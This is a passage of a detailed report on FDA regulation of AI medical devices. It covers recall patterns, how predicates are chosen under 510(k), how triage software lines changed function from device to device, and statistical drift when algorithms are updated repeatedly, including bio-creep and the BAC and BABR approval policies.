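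Lee and colleagues do think the timing is unusual. Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference comes from how recently the devices were cleared. Any recall of a device cleared in 2023 had to be early to happen by November 2024, so a young group of devices will always show a large share of early recalls.

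By Lee's count, 109 of the 182 recall events involved errors of diagnosis or measurement. In Chen's data, software design was the root cause of 42% of AI recalls, compared with 7% of recalls for 510(k) devices generally and 32% for devices that involve software. Firms were still investigating another 23% of the AI recalls, so the true share may be higher. Software faults are to be expected in AI devices, but a test on patients' data might find a wrong measurement before sale, while a comparison of two product descriptions would not.

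### Devices without clinical testing

Lee and colleagues sorted the AI devices by whether their public FDA summaries mentioned no testing, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial, in which researchers collect new data to test the device. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, told MedTech Dive that the lack of a requirement for clinical studies was one of the most important drivers of the recalls.

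One reason for caution is that, in the same analysis, whether the maker was publicly traded mattered more than validation did (odds ratio 5.9). Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another explanation is that they sell far more units, so more people can notice a fault.

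Ren and colleagues took up the question again with the 903 devices. The raw figures agree with Lee's:

| Clinical study in the FDA documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled. Programs sold with a machine, such as a scanner, had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, which is a larger difference. Machines have parts that break, so if they are also less likely to come with a clinical study, the lack of a study will seem to raise the risk of recall more than it does.

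Ren and colleagues put these and many other features into one statistical model. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware, it estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The risk without a study was now about a third higher, rather than three times as high. Both estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 1.2% to 12.7% with a study and from 1.6% to 16.8% without one. The data were limited, with only 43 recalled devices. The model is also designed to pull weak effects towards zero, so it may understate this one. Ren and colleagues accepted a feature as a risk factor if the model gave it an 80% probability of raising the hazard, which is a fairly low threshold.

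The link between missing studies and recalls probably exists, but its size is unknown. It also matters what counts as a "clinical study". Of the 505 devices that had one, Windecker and colleagues could find a randomised trial for only 12 and another prospective study for 41. The makers had used existing data for 193, and the public documents didn't give the design for the other 259. Lee and colleagues found no sign that a prospective trial was better than a test on existing data. Among recalled devices, those with a prospective trial averaged 2.0 recalls each, and those tested on existing data averaged 1.9.

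One study of AI devices looks at predicates and clinical testing together. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to read the FDA summaries of 1,227 AI devices. It tracked each device's first adverse-event report to FDA, which takes less to trigger than a recall because one malfunction can be enough. At any given time, devices whose main predicate had a recall were 6.5 times as likely to get a first report, and devices whose predicate had adverse-event reports were 9.2 times as likely. Devices whose hardware differed from the predicate's were 2.5 times as likely. Devices with clinical testing were less than half as likely to get a first report as those without (a hazard ratio of 0.43).

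Li and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The model agreed with human readers 98% of the time on the main predicate, but only 81% on whether there had been clinical testing. The ratio of 9.2 may also have little to do with the predicate as a standard of safety. A popular scanner collects reports because many hospitals use it, and its successor is likely to be popular too.

### Recalls after premarket approval

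If comparison were the main problem, one would expect fewer recalls among devices that FDA approves on their own evidence. There are more. Dubin and colleagues followed every device that came through either route from 2008 to 2017 until the end of 2019:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| With any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| With a class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
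| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

After adjusting for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a class I recall compared with devices cleared through 510(k). Most earlier studies had concluded the opposite because they examined only the routes that recalled devices had taken. In Dubin's data, too, 510(k) devices made up 97% of recalled devices, but they also made up 99% of all devices.

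A newer study supports the same conclusion. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August, examined 193 devices for treating patients that FDA gave premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. Of these, 68 (35.2%) had a serious recall by July 2025, and 20 (10.4%) had a class I recall, as Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

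This doesn't mean that premarket approval makes devices worse. FDA reserves it for the devices that can do the most harm. Of the 193, 72% were implants and 31% supported or sustained life. A fault that would lead to a class I recall in a heart pump might not in a wheelchair. FDA also monitors these devices more closely after sale, which uncovers more faults. In the *JAMA Health Forum* study, 40.0% of devices that FDA required to be studied further after approval had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of the rest. FDA may well have required those studies because it was already worried about the devices.

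Neither study compares similar devices that took both routes, so neither can show whether 510(k) lets through devices that premarket approval would stop. They do establish that clinical studies done before sale miss many faults. The main studies behind the 193 approvals followed patients for a median of six to nine months, and the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. Yet Mooghali and colleagues attributed 71.7% of the recalls to causes from before the device went on sale, most often its design. These faults were present during the trials, which were too short or too small to reveal them.

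The rate of serious recalls varied with the kind of trial. A third of the devices that the FDA approved on a study with no control group later had a class I recall, compared with 12.4% where the controls came from another period and 6.3% where researchers treated a control group at the same time. This supports comparing groups of patients, though not comparing product descriptions. Only 20 devices had a class I recall, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Most other features tested, including whether a device was the first of its class, had no significant association with serious recalls.

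Devices with premarket approval also change gradually. A maker can alter an approved device by filing a supplement, often with little or no clinical data. Dubin and colleagues cite research in which approved devices had accumulated a median of between 6.5 and 50 supplements, enough for some to become almost different products. *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests* (Schmitt, 2023) describes a study that linked supplements with a rise of about 30% in the risk of a recall. FDA lists such recalls under the original approval, so some of the recalls counted against premarket approval were caused by later changes.

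### What a recall count leaves out

A recall happens when someone notices a problem and reports it, and a firm or FDA then decides to act. If any of these steps fails, a dangerous device has no recall on record. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, without a formal recall. Laparoscopic morcellators cut up tissue inside the abdomen so that a surgeon can remove it through a small opening. They could spread cancer cells, and FDA responded with warnings instead of a recall. Makers can also correct a program with an update that nobody labels a recall, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their data on AI.

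A recall's class is a poor guide to the total harm. Dubin and colleagues point out that the ASR hip, recalled as class II, did much more damage to public health than a surgical stapler that FDA cleared in the same year and that was recalled as class I. The class doesn't reflect how many people already have the device in their bodies.

Many recalls have nothing to do with whether a device was as safe as its predicate, so a reviewer could compare the two designs perfectly and still miss the problem. Dhawan and colleagues list a 2024 recall of 287,892 sutures because a packaging machine had made holes in the wrapping, and a 2025 recall of a laser because its label lacked the required "DANGER" symbol. In Chen's data, faulty materials and poorly controlled manufacturing account for 22% of the root causes of recalls for 510(k) devices as a whole.

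A maker normally has a design before it names a predicate, so naming a different one would usually leave the device unchanged. The predicate can cause a failure only indirectly, for instance if FDA would have refused the device or demanded more tests without it. It is easier to see how a shared cause could make both devices fail. They may come from the same company and share a part or a factory, or belong to a type of product that often goes wrong, as metal-on-metal hips did. Matching, as in Kadakia's study, rules out some of these explanations, but not those that FDA's records don't cover.

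Whether a recalled predicate causes the later recall may not matter much to a reviewer, because it can be a useful warning either way, just as a family history of heart disease is a reason to check a patient. It matters more for reform, because a ban on recalled predicates could leave makers free to sell the same devices by citing different predicates.

### FDA's advice on choosing a predicate

On September 7, 2023, eight months after the studies by Kadakia and Everhart appeared, FDA published its draft advice to makers, FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023). A maker would first list all the devices that could legally serve as its predicate. It would then narrow the list by four criteria, preferring a device that

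- FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- has performed as expected since, judging by reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions;
- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use; and
- has had no recall related to its design.

In one of FDA's examples, the maker of a guidewire for the coronary arteries has four possible predicates. One often fractures, one has had a design-related recall and one relied on outdated tests, so the maker picks the fourth. The maker would explain this choice in the public summary of its submission. At present, a maker does not have to mention a predicate's ongoing recall (Medical Xpress, 2023).

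In 2018, FDA considered publishing a list of devices cleared against old predicates, starting with those more than ten years old, to push makers towards newer ones. It dropped the focus on age after public comment. FDA now reasons that an old implant may have long-term safety data that a new one can't have, while a recent software predicate may be better protected against cyberattacks. In another of its examples, a maker of spinal implants chooses a predicate with 15 years on the market over one with three. This fits what Everhart and colleagues found about age, at least for implants.

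FDA qualifies most of this advice with "whenever possible", and the document would not be binding even in final form. If the only available predicate has had a design-related recall, the maker can still use it, provided it explains how it has dealt with the problem. FDA's example is a bone sonometer, an instrument for assessing bone, with a single possible predicate. Makers of recent types of device will often be in this position, because the first device of that type that FDA authorised may be the only one there is.

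Makers may also lack the information to follow the advice. FDA concedes that the test methods behind a predicate are not always public. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two dated from before 1976, and six had no summary in FDA's database. The summaries of the other three mentioned bench tests but included no results or clinical data.

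The advice probably would not have stopped the ASR XL either. Its predecessor had not been recalled when DePuy cited it in 2008, and the early warnings were in an Australian registry, which is not among the databases that FDA tells makers to search. Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, said in Medical Xpress (2023) that ruling out recalled predicates altogether "requires Congressional action".

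The advice on predicates has made little progress in three years. In March 2026, FDA still marked it as a draft, "not for implementation". FDA's device centre sorts its planned guidance into an A-list of priorities, a B-list for which it hopes to have resources, and a third list, "Under Construction", for the rest. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the predicate draft on the third list, along with a document on when a 510(k) needs clinical data. Documents can move up from that list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that guidance on surgical robots, which was on the same list, is a priority for fiscal 2027.

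The centre has promised, resources permitting, to finalise, withdraw or reopen 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of public comment. According to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, the centre has done so for at least 90% of the drafts from every year since fiscal 2017. The three years for the predicate draft end in December 2026.

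## Image-reading AI and the devices it was compared with

FDA's draft advice would steer makers away from predicates that have failed. But a predicate with no record of failure can also be a poor baseline if it did a different job from the new device, as often happens with AI programs that read medical images.

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, examined AI devices that FDA cleared through 510(k) from 2019 to 2021. They built predicate networks by tracing each device's chain of predicates backwards, as other researchers had done for the ASR hip, and noted what task the AI did at each step. More than a third of the AI devices had an immediate predicate without AI. The task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, and they considered this a safety concern. They were worried about what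 the comparisons had failed to check, but had little evidence of actual harm, because they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI.

The pattern had changed little by 2024. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) covered the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, of which 159 came through 510(k). They could identify the main predicate for 155 of those. The 155 devices cited 141 different main predicates, of which 91 (64.5%) were on FDA's list of AI devices. The other 50, about a third, still had no AI, or at least none that FDA had listed.

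Only 4 of the 141 predicates (2.8%) had come through De Novo classification. The other 137 had reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. The median age of the predicates was 2.2 years. Makers have a reason to find a predicate even when the fit is poor, because the median 510(k) review in 2024 took 151 days and the median De Novo review took 372.

Most of these lines are simple, since 126 of the 155 devices (81.3%) relied on a single predicate. Few could therefore have the split predicate that critics saw in the ASR XL, but the function can still change from one device to the next.

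### From the brain to the lungs

Triage software reads scans as they come off the scanner and alerts a doctor to any that may show an emergency, so she opens those first. She still makes the diagnosis, and scans without an alert stay in the ordinary queue. FDA authorised the first of these programs, Viz.AI's ContaCT, through De Novo classification in February 2018. It looks for a blocked large artery in the brain, a cause of stroke.

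Less than six months later, FDA cleared BriefCase, from the Israeli company Aidoc, with ContaCT as its predicate. BriefCase looked for bleeding inside the skull. In 2019 Aidoc used that version as the predicate for a later version that also looks for clots in the arteries of the lungs. The details below come from FDA's announcement of ContaCT, the files in Innolitics' *ContaCT* and *BriefCase*, and the file Innolitics republishes for the first BriefCase.

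| | ContaCT | First BriefCase | Second BriefCase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision | February 13, 2018 | August 1, 2018 | April 15, 2019 |
| Predicate | None (De Novo) | ContaCT | First BriefCase |
| Intended use | Alert a specialist to a blocked brain artery | Alert a radiologist to bleeding in the skull | The same, and alert a radiologist to lung clots |
| Input | CT of the brain's arteries, with contrast dye | Plain CT of the head | The same, and CT of the lungs' arteries, with contrast dye |
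| Output | Alert and preview image on a phone | Alert and preview image on a desktop computer | Alert and preview image on a desktop computer |
| Test data | 300 CT images | 198 head scans from 3 hospitals | 184 lung scans from 3 hospitals |
| Standard for accuracy | Two neuroradiologists | 80% goal | 80% goal |

In fourteen months the line of devices went from detecting a blocked artery in the brain, to detecting a bleed, to detecting a clot in the lung. At the first step, Aidoc wrote that the indications "differ slightly", although drugs that dissolve a clot make bleeding worse. At the second, it described the two programs as "identical in all aspects" except for the images used in training. Both times it argued that the new program raised the same type of safety question as its predicate, which was whether it detects findings accurately. Any program that looks for something in a scan raises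 that question, and the answer can change between a device and its predicate, as with the larger metal ball in the ASR hip.

The first BriefCase flagged 93.6% of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and left 92.3% of the scans without one unflagged (its specificity). For lung clots the figures were 90.6% and 89.9%. These are slightly lower, but that doesn't show a loss of accuracy, because a bleed in the head and a clot in the lung are not equally hard to find. In the formula for a comparative safety criterion, h(new) counts missed clots and h(base) counts missed bleeds, so the difference between them doesn't show which device is safer.

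Aidoc used a performance goal instead of calculating that difference. A performance goal is a fixed numerical target that replaces a comparator. Sensitivity and specificity each had to exceed 80%, and even the lower ends of their confidence intervals did. So each new program passed, and nothing in FDA's files looks like a decline.

The same figure was used for other diseases. Innolitics gives a goal of over 80% accuracy for HealthPNX, Zebra Medical Vision's program for finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. HealthPNX then became the predicate for HealthCXR, which looks for fluid around the lungs and which, according to Innolitics, Zebra tested on 554 X-rays. FDA's regulation for triage software sets no accuracy figure, and in its summaries for bleeds and lung clots, Aidoc gave no reason for choosing 80%.

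An 80% goal is easier to defend for triage than for diagnosis. If the program misses a scan, the scan stays in the queue and the radiologist reads it when she would have anyway. But this holds only if doctors don't take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the test results suggest, because about half of the test scans showed the disease. If, in practice, 10% of patients scanned for a lung clot had one, the program would give about 91 correct alerts and 91 false ones per 1,000 patients. Whenever a radiologist opens a flagged scan early, other patients wait a little longer.

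### How the baseline for speed changed

Aidoc did have a real baseline for speed, which was how long scans ordinarily waited. For 59 scans in which the first BriefCase had correctly found a bleed, radiologists had taken an average of 72.6 minutes to open the scan, while the program would have sent an alert after 4.5 minutes. Aidoc put the potential saving at 68.1 minutes. The alert time doesn't include the radiologist's response, so the saving assumes that she opens the scan as soon as the alert arrives, as Aidoc acknowledged. A few very long waits also raise the average, and the median saving was 37 minutes.

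Since then the baseline for speed has changed too, from the hospital's ordinary queue to an earlier version of the same program. On January 27, 2026, FDA cleared a new version of Aidoc's program for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. According to FDA (2026), the predicate was Aidoc's earlier aneurysm program, and Aidoc compared how quickly the two versions sent alerts. The new version took an average of 45 seconds and the old one 252.

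For accuracy, Aidoc again used the 80% goal. On 544 scans from six US sites, the new version had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 91.6%. This time the predicate looked for the same disease, so Aidoc could have compared both programs on the same scans. The task had changed somewhat, though, because the old version flagged aneurysms above 5 mm on CT scans of the head's arteries, while the new one flags those of 3 mm or more on any contrast-enhanced CT that includes the brain. Smaller aneurysms are harder to see, so a somewhat lower sensitivity would be understandable. But a single figure for all sizes can't show whether the new version finds large aneurysms as well as the old one did.

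Aidoc's new test was also harder in another way, which shows that a change of function can come with better evidence. The test of the old version excluded scans with motion artifacts or severe metal artifacts, while the new one excluded only scans with an inadequate field of view.

### What counts as the same function

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the predicates of 98 computer-aided detection programs in radiology that FDA had cleared by October 2023. Of these, 67 did triage, 6 only marked possible abnormalities, and 25 helped with diagnosis. All 25 diagnostic programs descended from two De Novo devices: QuantX, for breast lesions, and OsteoDetect, for bone fractures. Some of the comparisons along the way look odd:

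| New program | What it looks for | Predicate | What the predicate looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara | Breast lesions | OsteoDetect | Bone fractures |
| Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS | Bleeding in the brain | QuantX | Breast lesions |
| EchoGo Pro | Coronary artery disease | Koios DS for Breast | Breast lesions |
| Critical Care | Collapsed lung | BoneView | Bone fractures |

Youssef and colleagues count ten diagnostic programs whose function didn't match that of the predicate device they claimed. The paper's totals vary a little between passages, so the examples are more reliable than the exact count.

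FDA had defined some of these categories to cover more than the first device's use. QuantX's category covers any lesion suspicious for cancer, so programs for prostate lesions and lung nodules fit it well enough. Bleeding in the brain falls outside that definition, and Youssef and colleagues question how equivalent it can be to a breast lesion.

After a mismatch, later devices in the line can still match their predicates. Eight later programs for breast lesions cited Transpara, which also looks for breast lesions. A reviewer who checked any of those eight against its predicate would find the same function, even though the line began with a device for broken bones. So a lot depends on the evidence a maker supplies when the function changes, and outsiders often can't judge it. In 56 of the 98 cases, the public summary gave no information about the reference standard. Another 27 mentioned experts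 without giving their qualifications, and only 7 used biopsies.

Youssef and colleagues found no mismatches among the 67 triage programs. This is surprising because they trace all 67 to ContaCT, and the line from ContaCT to BriefCase goes from a blocked artery to a bleed and then to another organ. They seem to have treated triage itself as the function, whereas they judged the diagnostic programs by disease and body part. BriefCase is also a mismatch if judged by disease and body part.

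The result therefore depends on how broadly one describes a function, and FDA's description of triage software is very broad. The regulation refers to "time sensitive radiological medical images" and doesn't name an organ or a disease. FDA wrote the category that way for ContaCT, so later makers could target a different organ and still fit the category. Harvey (2023), in *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?*, asks how a program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays can be the same as one that looks for aneurysms on head CT. He complains that FDA gives both the same product code because both do triage. HealthPNX and BriefCase actually have different codes, but both codes are for triage, so his point mostly stands.

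FDA was stricter about the surgical device for ablating heart tissue, where treating atrial fibrillation counted as a new intended use. There is a reasonable case for treating triage programs differently, because they all fit into a hospital's work in the same way and can fail in the same two ways, by missing a case or raising a false alarm. Their tests can therefore follow the same design. If every disease needed its own De Novo request, makers would wait months longer and FDA might learn little. This argument supports using the same kind of test for each disease, but it doesn't show that a program that is good at finding bleeds will be good at finding clots.

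The steps are also getting larger. *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc* (Hall, 2026) describes a triage product with 14 cleared indications, 11 of them new. Aidoc built it on a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The conditions Aidoc lists include appendicitis, pelvic fracture and spleen injury.

### Kim's argument about neural networks

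Youssef and Harvey criticise particular comparisons, though Harvey also doubts that any two AI models are alike. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, extends that doubt, arguing that substantial equivalence cannot work for neural networks at all. Programmers write ordinary software piece by piece, so a reviewer can read the code and see what each part is for. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. Its architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, reveals little about what it will do, because the same architecture can be trained to recognise speech or sort images. Two networks with the same technological characteristics may therefore not be equally safe.

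Kim supports this with two experiments. In the first, researchers trained four networks with the same architecture from different random starting points. Some learned features recurred reliably, but others had no counterpart in the other networks. In the second, researchers repeatedly retrained BERT, an early language model, with a new random final layer each time. According to Kim, accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. The second experiment is more relevant to safety because it measured accuracy, and two networks can use different features and still be equally accurate.

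Kim also thinks FDA has been far too permissive with devices whose technology differs from the predicate's, and finds it unclear how the agency decides what counts as a different question of safety. Kim's example is WRDensity, an AI program for assessing breast density that FDA cleared in 2020. Its line of predicates goes back to at least 1991 and includes many devices without AI. By Kim's count, 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices (96%) have come through 510(k).

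Kim thinks FDA should treat a neural network more like a drug. Nobody can reliably predict a drug's side effects from how it is meant to work, so regulators require trials in people. Kim proposes either moving medical AI to FDA's drug centre or creating a new centre for it, with clinical testing in both cases.

### Performance data and special controls

FDA doesn't rely on descriptions alone for triage software. The special controls for that category require the maker to test the program under a protocol written in advance and to show that it provides effective triage, so Kim's claim that 510(k) has no requirement for testing, "clinical or otherwise", is wrong here. The test must include enough patients from important subgroups for FDA to see how accurate the program is in each. The label must also describe situations in which the program may fail. Aidoc's tests on bleeds, clots and aneurysms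 were part of this system.

Such tests also counter much of the argument about random training, because the company sells the network it tested, even if a second training run might have produced a worse one. As Kim notes, current medical networks are "locked", meaning they do not keep learning in use.

The reply is weaker for other categories. According to Kim, nearly half of all AI devices are in the five largest categories, none of which has special controls relevant to AI. FDA's reviewers can still ask for data, so those devices may have been tested, but the public has little information to judge by. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 summaries from 2024 included both sensitivity and specificity. These measures may not suit some of the other programs, such as those that improve images, and reviewers see more than the summaries contain.

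The first BriefCase test included roughly a hundred scans with a bleed. A test of this size can support an overall figure but gives little information about subgroups, which the special controls also cover. For example, if 20 of those scans came from one type of scanner and the program found 18, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity on that scanner would run from about 68% to 99%.

The origin of the scans also matters. Kim cites a review in which 70 of 86 deep-learning systems in radiology did worse on external data. For the 2026 aneurysm program, Aidoc's test scans differed from the training scans "in time or center", so some may have come from a hospital that also supplied training scans. This is a fair test of whether the program merely memorised its training data, but a weaker test of how it will do at a new hospital.

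Even a good result on stored scans doesn't show that patients benefit. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a researcher named Ordóñez says that clearance establishes that a device is equivalent to something on the market, "not that using it makes patients better off". An alert helps a patient with a lung clot only if a doctor acts on it and treating the clot earlier makes a difference.

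So the reply is a reasonably good defence of how FDA reviews triage software, but it relies on the performance data rather than the predicate. Once FDA has BriefCase's results for lung clots, ContaCT's results for blocked arteries add almost nothing. The predicate's remaining role is largely administrative. It puts a new program into an existing category, which determines the special controls, and spares the maker a De Novo request. As Harvey points out, the European Union and the United Kingdom manage without this step, and auditors there judge each device on its own evidence and expect the maker to monitor it after sale.

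## Algorithms that are updated repeatedly, and how small losses add up

Aidoc compared the alert times of its 2026 aneurysm program with those of an earlier version. A software maker can repeat this kind of comparison often, because retraining a program is much easier than redesigning a hip implant. If each version only has to perform nearly as well as the last, the program can get steadily worse without failing any test.

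### The arithmetic of drift

The formula for a comparative safety criterion also works for a series of versions. Let h₀ be the first version's rate of harm, h₁ the rate after one update, and so on, with m as the margin. Suppose the baseline for each version is the one just before it, which makes it a rolling comparator. Then

h₁ ≤ h₀ + m

h₂ ≤ h₁ + m ≤ h₀ + 2m

and after n updates

hₙ ≤ h₀ + n × m

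Suppose a program finds 90% of tumours, and the regulator allows each update to lower that figure by up to one percentage point. After ten updates, the program could find only 80% and miss twice as many tumours as it did at first.

With a fixed comparator, every update is compared with the first version, so hₙ ≤ h₀ + m however many updates the maker issues. In the example, sensitivity cannot fall below 89%.

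The rolling formula gives the most a program can lose, and most programs would lose less. If each update had an even chance of adding or removing one point, the program would typically be about three points better or worse after ten updates. The usual test, based on the 95% confidence interval, also limits losses, since an update that is really one point worse passes only 2.5% of the time. But an update that is half a point worse is within the margin, so it will nearly always pass a large enough test. Ten such updates bring the program down to 85%.

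A fixed comparator does not protect gains made after the first version. Suppose the first five updates raise sensitivity from 90% to 96%. The sixth could then lower it to 89% and still pass, whereas a rolling comparator would require at least 95%. A regulator who wants to protect both the starting level and the later gains has to compare each update with every earlier version.

### Drift by chance

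Even a margin of zero would allow some drift. Suppose a regulator accepts an update only if a test shows an improvement at the 5% significance level. An update with no benefit then has a 5% chance of passing, and one that is very slightly worse has almost the same chance. If a maker tests 20 useless updates, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 updates, it is 92%.

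The problem is worse when developers train many candidates, score them all on the same data and keep the best. The top score is partly luck, so it overstates how well the model will do on new patients. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this leads to a bad decision. The study accepted any update that scored higher than the existing model on the data used to choose it, then scored each accepted update on separate data. In five collections of data sets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the model they would have replaced. The share was 38% to 64% where the apparent gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% where it was more than two points.

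Sunaryono's remedy divides the data into three parts, uses two to choose an update and the third to test it, and rotates until each part has been used for testing. The rule accepts an update only if even a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. The rule accepts fewer updates, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because an equally small random sample of the updates accepted under the simple rule contained more false improvements.

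### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians knew about drift before it became a concern for software updates. Once a drug has been shown to save lives, doctors generally consider it unethical to give trial patients a placebo instead, so a company with a new drug compares it with the existing one and tries to show that it is not much worse. If the next company then compares its drug with this new one, and so on, small losses can add up until an ineffective drug passes, a problem called bio-creep.

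Drug regulators often express the margin as a share of the old drug's benefit. If each new drug has to keep at least half the benefit of the one before, three replacements can reduce the original benefit to an eighth. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008), which later work on bio-creep often cites, sets conditions for relying on such comparisons. The old drug should have a large effect, researchers should have measured it precisely, ideally in several good trials, and those trials should be relevant to the new trial.

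Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, used simulations to estimate how often bio-creep would happen. Each series had 11 trials with 500 patients in each group. The first trial compared a placebo with a drug that had a large true effect, meaning that patients on the placebo had the bad outcome (a death, say) at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each of the other ten compared a new drug with an approved one, and the new drug had to keep at least half the benefit. They ran 1,000 series for each set of assumptions and counted a drug as ineffective if the ratio of the placebo rate to the drug rate was 1.1 or less.

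When each drug worked equally well in every trial, bio-creep was rare. Between 0% and 6% of series included the approval of an ineffective drug, depending on how good the new drugs tended to be. One reason is that the comparator was normally the approved drug with the highest estimated effect. A drug that passed but looked worse than the current standard did not become the next baseline, so small losses did not add up as they would if every newly approved drug became the baseline. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried choosing whichever comparator gave an ineffective drug its best chance of approval, and this made little difference. A company doesn't know the drugs' true effects, so it can't easily pick a weak comparator.

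The results were worse when a drug's effect varied from trial to trial. In one version, the share of patients whom this type of drug could help fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as could happen if patients who found a treatment stopped volunteering. Up to 16.3% of series then approved an ineffective drug, and up to 4.9% approved a harmful one. If new drugs also tended to resemble the current standard, which is likely when companies copy each other, the share of series that approved an ineffective drug reached 23% in one setting. It reached 48% in the worst case when the analysis treated the old drug's estimated effect as exact.

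Luck in the first trial mattered too. In one closely examined setting, the series in which an ineffective drug was later approved had started with a more inflated estimate of the first drug's benefit. A later drug judged to keep half of an overestimated benefit may have no benefit at all. The same problem could arise in lines of AI devices that begin with a De Novo grant.

Two other findings about medical trials also apply to software. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of passing a drug that should fail can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the switching makes the groups look alike. Mistakes in a reference standard can also make two versions of a program look alike. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the concern that makers of stents and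 heart valves may test each generation only against the last. Many of these trials would accept a new device with more than 1.5 times the old one's rate of bad outcomes. If three generations in a row each multiplied the rate by 1.5, it would more than triple.

For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends setting the margin partly from the older drug's original placebo trials, which is a form of fixed comparator.

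### Six policies for approving updates

In 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper on letting makers update AI devices without a new review each time. A maker would describe the changes it expected to make and file a protocol for checking them. The paper didn't specify what the protocol should contain. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) tried to do so in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They saw that a careless protocol would recreate bio-creep, and that it would happen as quickly as software can be updated.

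They began by defining an acceptable change. A program usually has more than one measure of accuracy, such as sensitivity and specificity. An update is acceptable if it is at most a margin ε worse on every measure and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, with aₖ for accuracy on measure k,

aₖ(new) ≥ aₖ(old) − ε for every k, and aₖ(new) > aₖ(old) for at least one k

The margin lets a maker accept useful trades that would otherwise be ruled out, such as losing a tenth of a point of specificity to gain ten points of sensitivity.

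But a series of acceptable changes can produce an unacceptable result. Suppose ε is 5 points. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after both, the program is 1.25 points worse than the original on both measures.

Feng and her co-authors' two protective policies guard against this by testing each update against earlier approved versions as well as the latest. The first, BAC (for "bad approval count"), treats an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. BAC adds up each test's risk of a bad approval over a window of recent rounds and keeps the total below a limit, which was 0.2 over 15 rounds in the simulations. That allows about one bad approval in 75 rounds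 on average. A maker that has used up the allowance must wait until older tests drop out of the window.

BABR (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios") allows more bad approvals for makers that produce real improvements. A new version becomes a benchmark if tests show it is better than the previous benchmark on one measure and no worse on the other. BABR limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. With a limit of 0.2, a maker that establishes three benchmarks within the window may have up to 0.8 expected bad approvals, compared with 0.2 for a maker that establishes none. BABR limits false benchmarks in the same way, so a maker can't earn a larger allowance by switching between two similar versions.

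Feng and colleagues proved that both policies stay within their limits if the patient population stays the same and each test uses newly collected data. They then compared the two policies with four simpler ones, running each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points. The table shows the results for sensitivity, and those for specificity were very similar.

| Policy | Comparator for an update | Final sensitivity, proposals steadily worse | Final sensitivity, proposals rise then go up and down | Average sensitivity, large improvements |
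|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | None, every update passes | Not reported | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | Earlier approved versions, with more allowance after real improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

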